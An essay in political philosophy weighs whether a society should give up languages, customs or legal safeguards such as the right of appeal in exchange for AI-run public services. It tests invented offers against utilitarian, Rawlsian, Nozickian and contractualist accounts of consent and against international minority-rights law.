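# Whether a society should accept cultural, linguistic or legal sacrifices in exchange for AI-guided pursuit of the common good

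## The question, and the words needed to discuss it

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to read medical scans, look for welfare fraud, teach children and answer citizens' questions, and companies offer them systems that would do much more. The promised benefit is usually some part of the common good, meaning what is good for a society as a whole, such as longer lives, better schools or less waste. Some offers also require sacrifices other than money. A system may work well only in English, only if everyone follows the same routine, or only if officials drop a legal safeguard that slows it down. When a society should accept such sacrifices, and how anyone could tell that it had agreed to them, are questions for political philosophy and law.

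Imagine a country of two million people. Nearly all speak a national language found nowhere else, and a hundred thousand people in the north have an older language of their own. A company offers an AI system to run the health service, deciding who sees which doctor, when, and which treatments the state pays for. Suppose the evidence is good and the system would prevent 400 early deaths a year. The company sets three conditions. Clinics must hold consultations and keep records in English, where the system makes the fewest mistakes. Northern families, who by custom bring dying relatives home and nurse them together, must follow the standard hospital schedule instead. And patients lose the right to have a human official reconsider a refusal of treatment, because appeals hold up the queue.

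### Three kinds of sacrifice

The country would give up a legal safeguard, the use of its languages in one part of life, and a custom. These losses differ in whether a later government could reverse them, whether money could make up for them, and who would bear them.

Parliament could quickly restore the right of appeal in law, but by then the appeals office would have closed and its staff would have found other work. Restoring the right also would not help patients who had died in the meantime. Courts can partly compensate for the loss by awarding damages for treatment wrongly refused. The loss falls on the individual patients who are refused treatment. Most people never appeal, so a majority may give up the right for little in return.

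When a language starts to lose ground, nobody notices at first. People speak English at the clinic and their own language at home. Then doctors stop coining words for new illnesses, medical students stop reading in the national language, and parents have one more reason to raise their children in English. Linguists call this domain loss, the retreat of a language from an area of life where another takes over. Reversing it takes speakers as well as a law, and it gets harder with each generation that grows up without the vocabulary. Money spent early, on translators or on making the AI system work in the smaller language, can prevent the loss. Paying speakers afterwards hardly compensates them, because nobody can use a language alone. The loss falls on the whole group and is a diffuse cost, meaning one spread over so many people or so many small steps that each share seems negligible.

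Customs are harder to classify. People often drop old ones gladly, and a change the northerners would have made anyway is no sacrifice. A family could go back to nursing its dying after five years of hospital schedules, but after fifty, few would remember how. The state could pay for visiting nurses and leave from work, which might save the custom in a changed form, but many families might find a payment for giving it up insulting. Only one region bears the burden here. The northerners may also stop minding as their preferences adjust to what is available, which philosophers call adaptive preference. A lack of complaints after twenty years would therefore be weak evidence that the bargain was a good one.

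### Two conceptions of the common good

Whether the offer serves the common good depends on what the common good is. On one conception, it is the sum of how well each member's life goes. According to classical utilitarianism, the best-known version, the right policy is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure over pain, counting everyone's equally. Other versions give extra weight to the worst off. All are forms of welfarism, the view that only the welfare of individuals ultimately matters.

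If each person saved gains 20 years, saving 400 people adds 8,000 years of life for every year the system runs. Spread over two million residents, that is 0.004 years each, or about a day and a half. On the sum view, the offer therefore lowers the total if the average resident loses something worth more than a day and a half of life every year. Losing one's own language at the doctor's, the right of appeal and the northern custom could plausibly be that bad in combination, so a careful welfarist might well turn the company down. But these losses are hard to measure. Asked what she loses by using English at the clinic, a resident may well answer "nothing much", and rounding two million such answers down to zero can hide a loss as large as the gain. It also matters who bears the loss. If it all fell on the north, each northerner would have to lose the equivalent of 29 days of life a year before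 the simple sum turned against the offer.

The other conception starts from a relationship among citizens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good*, members of a political community owe it to one another to look after certain interests they all share. The common good consists of those interests and the facilities that serve them. The facilities may be material (roads, clean water), cultural (museums) or institutional (courts, civil liberties), and they need not benefit everyone. Support for the arts can belong to the common good because it helps people understand one another, even though some citizens never see a play.

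On this second conception, a language may be part of the common good. How firmly it belongs depends on which interests we think citizens share. Aristotle thought they shared an interest in a way of life that people can only lead together, as actors can only put on a play together. Natural law thinkers such as John Finnis hold related views, and so, in part, does the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. If that is right, a people's language is part of their shared way of life, and giving it up is a loss to the common good. The minister who defends the offer "for the sake of the common good" is then counting the gain in health but not the harm to the language, which also affects the common good. The American philosopher John Rawls defined the shared interests more narrowly, as equal basic liberties and a fair chance at the better positions in society. On his account, a language matters mainly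 as a means to those things, and English might serve as well or better.

These views also differ on how to treat the interests of particular groups, which matters a great deal to the northerners. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls communal conceptions, citizens should set aside the interests of their own region or trade, while under distributive conceptions, what matters is how an arrangement treats each group's competing claims. Someone with a communal view could protect the national language, which nearly everyone shares, and still dismiss the northern language as a sectional concern. Appeals to shared life therefore don't guarantee that a minority within the society will be protected.

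Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) is a current statement of the shared-life view. Leo ties the common good to the right of peoples to exist and to keep their identity, drawing on John Paul II's 1995 speech to the UN General Assembly, *Address of His Holiness John Paul II*. John Paul II argued that people belong to one human family but are bound more closely to particular groups, from the household up to the nation. He described the rights of nations as human rights at the level of community life. He also argued that a nation's right to exist implies a right to its own language and culture, which he called the expression of its "spiritual 'sovereignty'". As evidence, he cited his native Poland, whose culture had survived the loss of its political independence.

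John Paul II also held that a nation need not have a state of its own, so in the invented offer the northerners could qualify as well as the country. A nation may shape its life by its own traditions only if it respects basic human rights and does not oppress its minorities. He admitted that "nation" is hard to define, which is a real weakness in a right that nations are supposed to hold. The right protects a nation from being overruled or absorbed but leaves open what it may decide about itself, so a nation that freely chose English for its clinics would arguably be exercising the right.

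In the same speech, John Paul II attacked utilitarianism, blaming it for the idea that subjugating a weaker nation is good if it serves the national interest. This charge does not apply to classical utilitarians, who count the welfare of the subjugated people too. A better answer draws on John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, who wanted citizens to take an active interest in their common affairs because such citizens make for the best political arrangement overall. A welfarist can value a language in the same way. If people live better with a shared language and suffer when it shrinks, total welfare already includes those effects, so there is no need for a separate good belonging to "the people" over and above the persons.

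Welfarists and people who hold the shared-life view still disagree about a case in which the language disappears and no individual is ever worse off. The grandchildren speak English, live longer and miss nothing. Welfarists see no loss, while those who hold the shared-life view see a community that has ended and another that has taken its place. The two sides will mostly agree about an offer with effects over a few years, because living speakers would feel the damage. They disagree when the effects extend over two or three generations, which is also how long languages take to disappear.

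### Rights as limits, and rights as means

Many philosophers would object to applying this arithmetic to the right of appeal at all. Robert Nozick, an American defender of the minimal state, argued in 1974 that rights are "side constraints", which limit what one may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than goals to be achieved as far as possible. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* gives the example of a sheriff who can prevent a riot, and save ten innocent people, by executing one innocent man. If rights were goals, the sheriff might have to execute him to minimize rights violations. Nozick thought the execution would still be wrong. In a passage quoted by Essential Scholars (2022), he argues that using a person for the ends of others ignores that this person is separate from them and has only one life.

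The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps in a card game. A right beats an ordinary public aim, such as greater national wealth, as a trump beats any ordinary card. It may still lose to a higher trump, and the entry on rights in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few if any rights defeat every other consideration in all circumstances. This matters here because the company offers to save 400 lives, and the people it would save may have their own rights to medical care. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson added that when a right is justifiably overridden, its holder may still be owed something. A starving man may be justified in eating the pie on your window sill, but he still owes you an apology and, if he can afford it, the price of the pie. By the same reasoning, a state that justifiably ended appeals would still owe something to the patients it had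 wrongly refused.

The strictest rule comes from Rawls, who denied in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a greater good for many can make up for some people's loss of freedom. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), he specified that the state may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties and never for the public good, even when the people who lose the liberty also share the gains. This rules out what is probably the company's best argument, that every patient who gives up the right of appeal also gets better care.

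Rawls kept the rule workable by confining it to a short list: freedom of thought and conscience, political liberties, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, and the protections of the rule of law. He warned that a longer list would bring back the open-ended balancing he wanted to avoid. He also distinguished restricting a liberty from regulating it. A two-week deadline for appeals would presumably be regulation, whereas abolishing appeals looks like restriction. The priority of these liberties holds only under reasonably favourable conditions, where a society can establish them effectively, though he did not think this required much wealth. The right of appeal plausibly falls under the rule of law, but the list does not include speaking one's own language to a doctor or nursing a dying parent at home. Rawls's strongest protection therefore covers one of the three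 sacrifices, and the other two have to be defended with weaker arguments.

Utilitarians accept rights too but explain them differently. For Mill, a person has a right to something when society ought to defend their possession of it, and society ought to do so because total welfare is greater as a result. The American philosopher Warren Quinn disagreed. He argued that people should have the main say over their own bodies and minds because of what they are, and that an arrangement that denied them this would be a grave indignity even if it worked. The psychologist Joshua Greene defends rights on practical grounds. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), he argues that they can shield moral progress once a society has settled a question, so that nobody needs to reopen the case against torture each time an official claims a good reason for it. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink, 2024) describes a middle position,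 on which rights are weighty reasons that often decide a debate but are sometimes outweighed.

In practice, both camps would first ask the company whether appeals really cause the deaths and whether more appeal officers would solve the problem. They would disagree only if the 400 lives do depend on ending appeals. Mill's approach would then point towards accepting, while Rawls's would not.

### Four kinds of consent

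On Nozick's view a constraint protects people from what others do to them without their consent, so a patient who freely waives her right of appeal has no complaint. It therefore matters what counts as consent, and people use the word to mean at least four different things.

Explicit consent is agreement that someone states, by signing a form or saying yes. It is the easiest kind to verify, though a signature shows little about what the signer understood. Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct. John Locke thought that a person who merely travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws. David Hume objected that, by the same reasoning, a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. A patient who keeps going to the only clinic in town after it switches to English is closer to Hume's passenger than to someone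 who has accepted an offer.

Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under specified conditions. A famous example is Rawls's original position in *A Theory of Justice*, where he imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their class, their talents or even their idea of a good life. He is clear that no such meeting ever took place. Applying this to the offer would mean asking what residents would choose if they did not know whether they were northerners or whether they would be among the 400. This is a good way to find out whether the terms are fair, but it is poor evidence that anyone has agreed to them, because the government has still not asked the residents.

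The last kind is collective consent, which a group gives through its own procedure, such as a referendum, an act of parliament or the decision of a tribal council. It binds members who voted no. For a shared language there may be no alternative, since two million people cannot each choose which language the health service uses. But it is hard to say which group must agree. A national referendum could pass with 90 percent in favour while every northerner voted against. Someone who thinks as Nozick does would say that no majority can waive the dissenters' right of appeal, even if it can decide the language of medical records.

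### What international law protects

International law addresses both the sacrifice and the benefit. Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, forbids states to deny members of ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities the right to enjoy their culture, practise their religion or use their language with others in their group. *CCPR General Comment No. 23* (1994), from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explains that these rights belong to individuals but depend on the group's ability to maintain its culture, language or religion. States may therefore have to take active steps to support the group, and they must protect it against their own officials and against private parties, which would include a company selling software. The Committee also holds that culture can include a way of life tied to the land, such as fishing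 or hunting, and that protecting it may require measures to give members of minorities an effective part in decisions that affect them.

Article 27 protects only minorities within a state, so it could help the northerners but not the national language, however few people speak it worldwide. Even for minorities, the core of the right is to use their language among themselves, in private or in public. The UN Human Rights Committee notes that an accused person who understands the language of the court has no right under the Covenant to insist on another. If the Covenant doesn't give such a right in a criminal trial, it probably doesn't give patients a general right to be treated by a doctor in their own language. Article 1 separately gives peoples a right to self-determination, but nobody can bring a claim under it through the Covenant's individual complaints procedure.

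The benefit has legal backing too. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to take part in cultural life and to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The invented government could therefore cite it to support accepting the system, and the northerners could cite it to oppose the terms. The UN General Assembly's Declaration on the Right to Development (1986), which is not a binding treaty, adds that people should participate actively and freely in development and share fairly in its results.

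## Five tests of consent, applied to one invented offer

A second invented offer, with round numbers, helps show where theories of consent disagree. A country has 900,000 speakers of a majority language and 100,000 speakers of a minority one. A company offers an AI planner that would run public services well enough to give everyone 10 units of welfare. In return, all schools and courts must use the majority language, and the country must adopt a single legal code. Each majority member loses 1 unit because some local legal customs disappear. Each minority member loses 30 because children can no longer study in their own language and families can no longer settle inheritances under their own law. A majority member ends up 9 units better off, and a minority member 20 units worse off. The gains total 8.1 million units and the losses 2 million, which leaves a net gain of 6.1 million.

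Nobody has measured such a unit, but we assume for now that it is worth the same to everyone. Economists and philosophers have devised at least five tests for whether a society could be said to agree to a bargain like this. Only one of them, a vote, involves asking people. The others concern what people could accept, or would accept under some condition, so they show hypothetical consent at best.

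### Could the winners pay the losers?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a reform is an improvement if those who gain from it could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. The offer easily passes this test. The 100,000 losers would need 20 units each, or 2 million in total. Each of the 900,000 winners would give up about 2.22 units and still be about 6.78 units ahead.

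The offer passes this test whether or not anyone compensates the losers. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, quotes Kaldor on the repeal of England's Corn Laws in 1846. The repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landlords. Kaldor thought an economist only had to show that everyone else could make up the landlords' losses and still be better off. Whether the landlords should actually get the money was "a political question".

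This is a weak test of consent. A minority member who learns that the majority could have paid her, and didn't, has no reason to feel that she agreed to anything. Hicks (1939) wrote in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that past reforms had usually gone through without compensation, and that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He did not think the losers always deserved payment, but he wanted economists to consider each reform together with a scheme for paying them, and to count any damage the scheme would do to production. In the invented country, the majority gains 8.1 million units and the minority needs 2 million, so compensation is possible even if only about a quarter of what the majority gives up reaches the minority as welfare.

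Hicks also wanted to avoid comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. He likened such comparisons to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Any total requires weights, and he saw no reason to prefer one set of weights to another, equal weights included. He would therefore have refused to calculate the 6.1 million. His test requires only that each person, after the payment, is at least as well off in her own judgment as before. As Feldman points out, the payment must be in goods or money, since nobody can hand over welfare. So the offer passes only if a minority member would accept some sum for her language.

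With real goods, a change and its reversal can both pass the test. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that this can happen when a reform yields more of one good and less of another. The winners could compensate the losers for making the change, and those who would gain from undoing it could also compensate everyone else for going back. The planner is a reform of this kind, since it brings better public services but fewer minority-language schools. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails.

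A stricter test is whether the offer is a Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Such a change leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, so we could expect everyone to support it. The offer fails because 100,000 people lose. It passes if each majority member actually pays 2.22 units, though the minority then only breaks even. A payment of 2.9 units would leave all one million people exactly 6.1 units ahead.

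Pareto's test comes closest of the five to asking each person separately for consent, but like any rule that gives each person a veto, it is hard to meet. Hicks conceded that no simple economic reform could meet it in a market economy, since every change in prices hurts either buyers or sellers.

### A vote, and a choice made blind

If people voted for their own interests, the offer would pass a referendum by 900,000 votes to 100,000. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that such a result should bind everyone, because a community can act as one body only if it goes where the majority takes it. The mathematician Kenneth May added to the case in 1952 by proving that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only method that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie.

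A vote counts how many people gain, but not how much. The total would turn negative if minority members lost more than 81 units each, yet the referendum would pass by the same margin even if they each lost 300.

John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, proposed in the 1950s that people should judge a social arrangement as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Here that means a 90 percent chance of gaining 9 units and a 10 percent chance of losing 20. The expected gain is 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.1 units, so someone who wants the highest expected welfare accepts the offer. This equals the average gain across the population, as Harsanyi intended, because he meant the thought experiment as an argument for a form of utilitarianism.

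John Rawls, whose original position works in a similar way, rejected the assumption of equal odds. He thought that people choosing the basic terms of their society for life, with no grounds for assigning probabilities, should look first at the worst position they might end up in. If everyone starts at 100 units, refusing the offer leaves the worst-off at 100 and accepting it leaves them at 80, so people following this rule would refuse. Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by such a rule. Someone who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a good job in another city because the plane there might crash. Rawls could reply that he meant the rule only for basic institutions, which include courts.

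Rawls's rule protects the people who are worst off, though, and they may not be the ones who lose most. If the minority had started at 130 units and the majority at 100, the same offer would leave them at 110 and 109. The lowest position would rise from 100 to 109, so under the rule people should accept the offer, even though each minority member still loses 20 units. The rule would therefore not protect a prosperous linguistic minority from such a loss. Rawls himself applied it to income, opportunities and similar goods, not to welfare.

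### The greatest individual complaint

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon lets people argue with full knowledge of their own positions. According to his *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so a group cannot add up many small complaints to outweigh one large one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that a reasonable person withdraws her objection once she sees that every alternative would burden somebody else more. If the government accepts the offer, a minority member can complain of losing 20 units. If it refuses, a majority member can complain of missing out on 9. The minority member's complaint is larger, so the offer fails, and would still fail with a majority of 900 million.

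The ban on pooling has some awkward results. In an example from the philosopher John Taurek, the tide is about to drown five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock in time. Compared one against one, the swimmers' complaints are equal, which suggests that the lifeguard should toss a coin. Most people think he should go to the five. In a harder case, which draws on the work of the British philosopher Derek Parfit, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years, or a million people each suffer it for a hundred years less a day. The lone sufferer has the greatest complaint, but it is hard to believe that one extra day should decide whom to spare.

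Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now regards the strict one-against-one comparison as a mistake. The lone swimmer must consider everyone's reasons. His reason for wanting rescue is matched by that of one of the five swimmers on the other rock, which leaves four more such reasons, so he cannot reasonably object when the lifeguard saves the five. The number of people therefore matters, although each person still objects only on her own behalf.

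When the burdens differ in size, someone has to decide how many small ones match a large one, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general account of how to do so. The invented country has nine majority members for every minority member. If fewer than nine gains of 9 units are enough to match one loss of 20, the majority's reasons prevail and the government may accept the offer. If it takes more than nine, a minority member can still reasonably object. By simple addition, 2.22 gains would match the loss, but Scanlon denies that reasons add up in this way.

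Scanlon also thinks some gains do not count at all in some decisions. Suppose a technician is in great pain in a television transmitter room, and helping him means interrupting a match that a huge audience is watching. In Scanlon's view, the viewers' enjoyment has no bearing on whether to help, however many viewers there are, though the company should consider it when scheduling routine maintenance. So it matters what the majority's 9 units consist of. One can reasonably weigh earlier cancer diagnoses against the loss of minority-language schools, but shorter queues for parking permits may not count at all.

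Another part of his argument favours the minority. People have reason to care about what it is like to live under a principle, as well as what a single act does to them, and above all they want security. If a principle let the government close a group's schools and courts whenever the total gain was large enough, anyone in a religious, regional or political minority would have something to fear, including many speakers of the majority language. The figure of 1 unit for a majority member's loss does not include this fear.

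So far the only alternative to accepting has been refusal. Suppose the company could also build a bilingual planner, which would leave the schools, courts and legal customs alone but work less well, giving everyone 7 units. The total would be 7 million, more than the original offer yields, and nobody would lose anything.

| Test | Original offer compared with refusal | Original offer compared with the bilingual planner |
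|---|---|---|
| Kaldor and Hicks | Passes: winners could pay 2.22 each | Fails: winners gain 1.8 million, losers lose 2.7 million |
| Pareto | Fails unless the winners pay | Fails |
| Majority vote | Passes, 90 to 10 | Passes, 90 to 10 |
| Harsanyi | Passes: +6.1 expected | Fails: 6.1 against 7 |
| Rawls (equal start) | Fails: the worst-off fall by 20 | Fails: −20 against +7 |
| Scanlon (1998 version) | Fails: complaint of 20 against 9 | Fails: complaint of 27 against 2 |

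Majority members who vote in their own interest would still choose the original, because it gives them 9 units instead of 7. The bilingual planner is better by every other standard in the table. A minister who defends the company's terms by comparing them with nothing therefore skips the most important comparison, which is with the bilingual planner, and a referendum might not correct the omission.

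### Prospects or outcomes

Everyone in the invented country knows beforehand who will lose, but in practice often nobody does. Suppose instead that the new legal code makes one person in ten, chosen at random, 20 units worse off and everyone else 9 units better off. Contractualists (philosophers in Scanlon's tradition) disagree about how to treat such a case.

The ex ante ("beforehand") view compares each person's prospects. Everyone has the same 90 percent chance of gaining 9 units and 10 percent chance of losing 20, an expected gain of 6.1 units, so nobody has a complaint and the offer passes. The ex post ("afterwards") view considers how each person's life turns out. By then 100,000 people have lost 20 units each, and their complaint is greater than anyone else's, so the offer fails, just as it did when the losers were a linguistic minority.

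The ex post view seems to rule out driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits greatly from cars until a driver who has done nothing wrong runs him over. Looking back, Bob has a stronger complaint against allowing cars than anyone has against banning them, and someone would have a similar complaint against almost any useful activity in a large population. The ex ante view permits driving, but when everyone faces the same odds, it gives the same answer as Harsanyi's sum of expected welfare, and contractualists wanted an alternative to that.

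It also has difficulty when people face different odds. Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with modern conveniences. He bears a small risk from falling debris and expects no benefit from air travel, so he has a complaint even before any debris falls. One answer is that Jeb, like everyone else, benefits from a broader principle that lets people pursue their own ways of life, even if some of these put others at slight risk. That answer doesn't help the company, because the minority in the original offer faces a certain loss, and a general freedom to live in one's own way would protect the minority's schools at least as well as it protects airlines.

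Ignorance can also change the verdict. In an example from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz, a hundred workers are in a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only one person, Z, can disarm it, and Z will certainly catch pneumonia by doing so. If Z does nothing, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Each worker has a one percent chance of that injury, which counts as a tenth of a pneumonia. If we judge complaints by each person's prospects, Z has the strongest one and may refuse, even though everyone knows that somebody will then suffer ten times as much as Z would have.

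A company could exploit this by keeping secret which 100,000 people its planner would harm. Each citizen would still see only a one-in-ten risk, so the offer would pass, but it would fail once the company published the list. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a rule that would prevent this by discounting a complaint only for objective risk, meaning real chance in the world, and not for what people don't know. If the facts already determine who will lose, the losers' complaints count in full.

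*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues for judging outcomes, because the implications of judging prospects (the ex ante view) are too hard to accept. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues more narrowly that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of a useful but risky practice should be compensated. This seems right, since if a fair gamble settles every complaint in advance, the person who loses has no claim left. Most contractualists, including Scanlon, now hold either the ex ante view or some mixture of the two. A government could sensibly mix them too, by adopting a policy based on everyone's prospects and setting money aside at the start for whoever loses.

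### Ten small reforms

The original offer is a single package with an obvious loss. Now suppose the company proposes ten separate reforms over twenty years. One standardises hospital appointments, another school timetables, another the land registry, and each brings everyone 1 unit of welfare with a visible loss of 0.1. After nine reforms everyone is 8.1 units ahead, and the tenth looks just like the others. But the country also has local courts, worth 15 units to each person, where neighbours settle disputes in their own dialect before a judge they know. Each reform takes away some of the courts' business, and after the tenth they close. Over the ten reforms, everyone gains 10 units but loses 1 in visible losses and 15 from the closure of the courts, ending up 6 units worse off.

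Each reform passes all five tests when judged by its visible effects. Everyone gains 0.9 units, so nobody needs compensation, nobody votes against it, the worst-off do better and no one has a complaint. Together, the ten reforms fail all five tests because everyone loses. A stricter standard of consent would not have helped, since each reform already had unanimous support, and people needed to consider all ten at once.

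The American economist Alfred Kahn called this the tyranny of small decisions in 1966. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which ran in all weathers. Travellers drove or flew when the weather was good, the railway could not survive on the remaining business, and the service ended. Nobody had decided that Ithaca should have no train in a snowstorm. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes a passage in which Kahn imagines a hundred consumers whose separate purchases lead the market to a large result that they might have voted against if asked.

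Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* proposes offering people the full range of alternatives in one large bundle. Only a government can do this, and it often fails to, through lack of foresight or under pressure from special interests. In the invented country, voters would reject the ten reforms as a bundle and would be wise to choose the first nine. But somebody would have to know in advance that the local courts were worth 15 units and could survive nine reforms but not ten. A government will rarely know either figure, but it could track how many cases the courts hear and agree beforehand on a level at which it will pause the reforms.

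It is also hard to say which reform did the damage. The tenth finished off the courts only because the other nine had weakened them, and in a different order another reform would have come last. Parfit wrote about such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, which the New Statesman retells, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. By evening the victims are in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of its effects on other people even if nobody could perceive those effects.

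He also thought it a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects. Petersson discusses this error in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*. In *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit changed his mind and decided that one never needs to appeal to the effects of what people do together. If so, the wrong each torturer does has to rest on his own contribution, however slight. Such harms also occur outside thought experiments. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) begins with the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which killed some people, made others ill, and did many more slight harms that they supposedly could not perceive.

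Scanlon explains the wrong differently, and his explanation suits shared institutions better. One polluter may shorten other people's lives by less than a minute, a trivial harm by itself. The polluter does wrong by breaking an established rule that protects everyone from the accumulated harm. If a society needs such a rule but has none, people have a duty to help establish one, and behaving well in private is not enough. A villager who keeps taking her disputes to the local court while all her neighbours use the planner will not save the court. She would do more good by campaigning for a rule that certain cases must start there.

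The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such campaigns rarely get going. A large group may have a strong common interest, but each member benefits from success whether or not she helped, so most wait for the others. Suppose citizens learn before the tenth reform that each of them would lose 14.1 units from it. A villager who spends her evenings campaigning gives up, say, 2 units. If her effort raises the chance of success by one in a hundred thousand, it is worth 0.00014 units to her. The company could lose its whole contract, so it will gladly pay for lobbyists.

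The 100,000 minority speakers in the original offer are somewhat better placed to organise, because each has 20 units at stake and they already share schools, newspapers and perhaps churches. Olson would still expect many free riders in a group that large, and the company's terms would close the schools.

### The price of a language

The argument depends mostly on the 30 units that each minority member loses, and nobody knows how to measure that loss. Some tests need a more accurate figure than others. The total stays positive, and the winners could still compensate the losers, until the loss reaches 91 units. The offer fails Scanlon's original rule once the loss exceeds 19 units, and Pareto's once it exceeds 10. A rough estimate may therefore be enough for a utilitarian but not for a contractualist.

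An economist would probably try to measure the loss in money. She could ask members of the minority how much they would pay to keep their language in schools and courts, or how much they would demand to give it up. Feldman shows that two standard money measures of the same change generally differ, even for someone buying ordinary goods. For a language the gap could be enormous, because people's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. *CBA Generalized* objects on similar grounds that the compensation test approves forced transfers from the poor to the rich but never from the rich to the poor. A poor family might be able to offer only 500 euros to keep its schools yet refuse 500,000 to lose them, so officials who wanted a low price could ask only what the family would pay.

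Some people would refuse any sum. If even one minority member sincerely does, no payment can fully compensate her, and the offer strictly fails the Kaldor-Hicks test. Survey researchers often treat such refusals as protests and leave them out of the average, which lets them calculate a figure but excludes the people who object most.

People do trade their languages for other things. Parents who speak a small language at home may choose a majority-language school because it leads to better jobs, so some compensation is evidently enough for them. But they make that choice while other families still speak the language around them, so it reveals little about what compensation they would demand if the last school teaching in their language were to close. Their choice also affects other families, whose children now have one fewer person to talk to in that language. Hicks himself warned that people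 affect one another's prosperity in many ways that nobody pays for, and that some of the gravest questions about the individual and society are hidden in these effects.

### People who stop minding, and people not yet born

Suppose the government accepts the offer and surveys the minority thirty years later. The respondents have grown used to majority-language courts and put their loss at 5 units instead of 30. On those figures, each respondent is 5 units ahead, nobody has lost, and the offer passes all five tests in retrospect. The reform appears justified, but largely because it changed the people being surveyed.

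In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compared people who adapt their preferences to what they can get with the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have used the same idea to explain why very deprived people sometimes report that they are content. Dismissing all adapted preferences as unreliable would go too far, because someone who moves abroad and comes to love her new country has adapted too, and the minority's attachment to its language is itself a product of upbringing. A better test is whether people had a real alternative while their preferences were changing, and whether they would still endorse the result if they knew how it came about. Respondents who could have sent their children to a minority-language school and chose not to give better evidence than respondents whose schools had closed. It would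 also help to record what people say before the reform, when they still know what they stand to lose.

People not yet born can't vote or answer surveys, though they may be most of the people who live with the result. Contractualists can still include them because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can consider whether a future person could reasonably reject a principle without having to bargain with her. But large reforms also affect who will exist. Different schools and jobs lead different couples to meet, and after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have existed without the planner. A great-granddaughter of the minority may regret the lost language, but she can't say that the offer made her worse off, since she would not have existed without it.

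Parfit called this the non-identity problem. In a talk, he argued that acts which greatly lower the quality of future lives are just as wrong when they are worse for no particular person, and admitted that many who had written about the problem disagreed. Utilitarians can compare total well-being, but contractualists need to identify someone who has a complaint. One suggestion is that the great-granddaughter can object to the disregard her ancestors' government showed for later generations, whoever they turned out to be.

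Counting future people can also favour accepting the offer. If the minority's descendants grow up in the majority language and feel no loss from it, each of them might gain 9 units like everyone else. With 100,000 people in each generation, three generations would gain 2.7 million units, more than the 2 million their ancestors lost. Those who hold the shared-life view of the common good will still reject this calculation.

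### The cost of refusing

Defenders of the planner have a strong reply to all this. Refusing the offer also burdens people who did not agree to the refusal. If 100,000 minority members veto the offer, 900,000 others each go without 9 units. Scanlon himself writes that discussions of what morality demands tend to dwell on those who would have to make a sacrifice, when one must also consider whether those who would have benefited have sufficient reason to accept their fate if the sacrifice is not made.

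Pareto's test is especially open to this reply because it favours whatever already exists. If the planner had been running for years and the minority asked to scrap it and get its schools and courts back, each minority member would gain 20 units and each majority member would lose 9. The change would make some people worse off, so it would fail the test, just as introducing the planner did. Scanlon's original comparison doesn't depend on history in this way, because the minority member's 20 outweighs the majority member's 9 whether the planner is a proposal or has been in place for decades.

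But his original rule does badly when offers are repeated. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) reproduces a passage about a community of just over a million people who can repeatedly choose between giving one person an extra year of life, about half a million minutes, and giving a million others one extra minute each. Favouring the one large claim seems right every time. Yet if the community does so once for each member, everybody gains a year but forgoes two, and so dies a year earlier than necessary.

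Suppose the planner makes ten offers, each of which costs a different tenth of the population 20 units per person and gives everyone else 9. After all ten, everyone is 61 units ahead. A society that let the greatest complaint decide each time would have refused them all. If the same minority loses every time, however, its members end up 200 units down and everyone else ends up 90 units up. It is reasonable to accept occasional losses for the common good when the losses rotate. Linguistic minorities have less reason to expect that, because a reform that standardises language will nearly always make somebody else's language the standard.

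How much a majority member loses by refusing also depends on what else is available. If the alternative is no planner, she gives up 9 units so that the minority can keep its schools and courts, which is a great deal to ask if those units are years of life for people who are ill now. If the company could build the bilingual version instead, she gives up 2 units.

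## Whether an AI that governs better than people would have the right to govern

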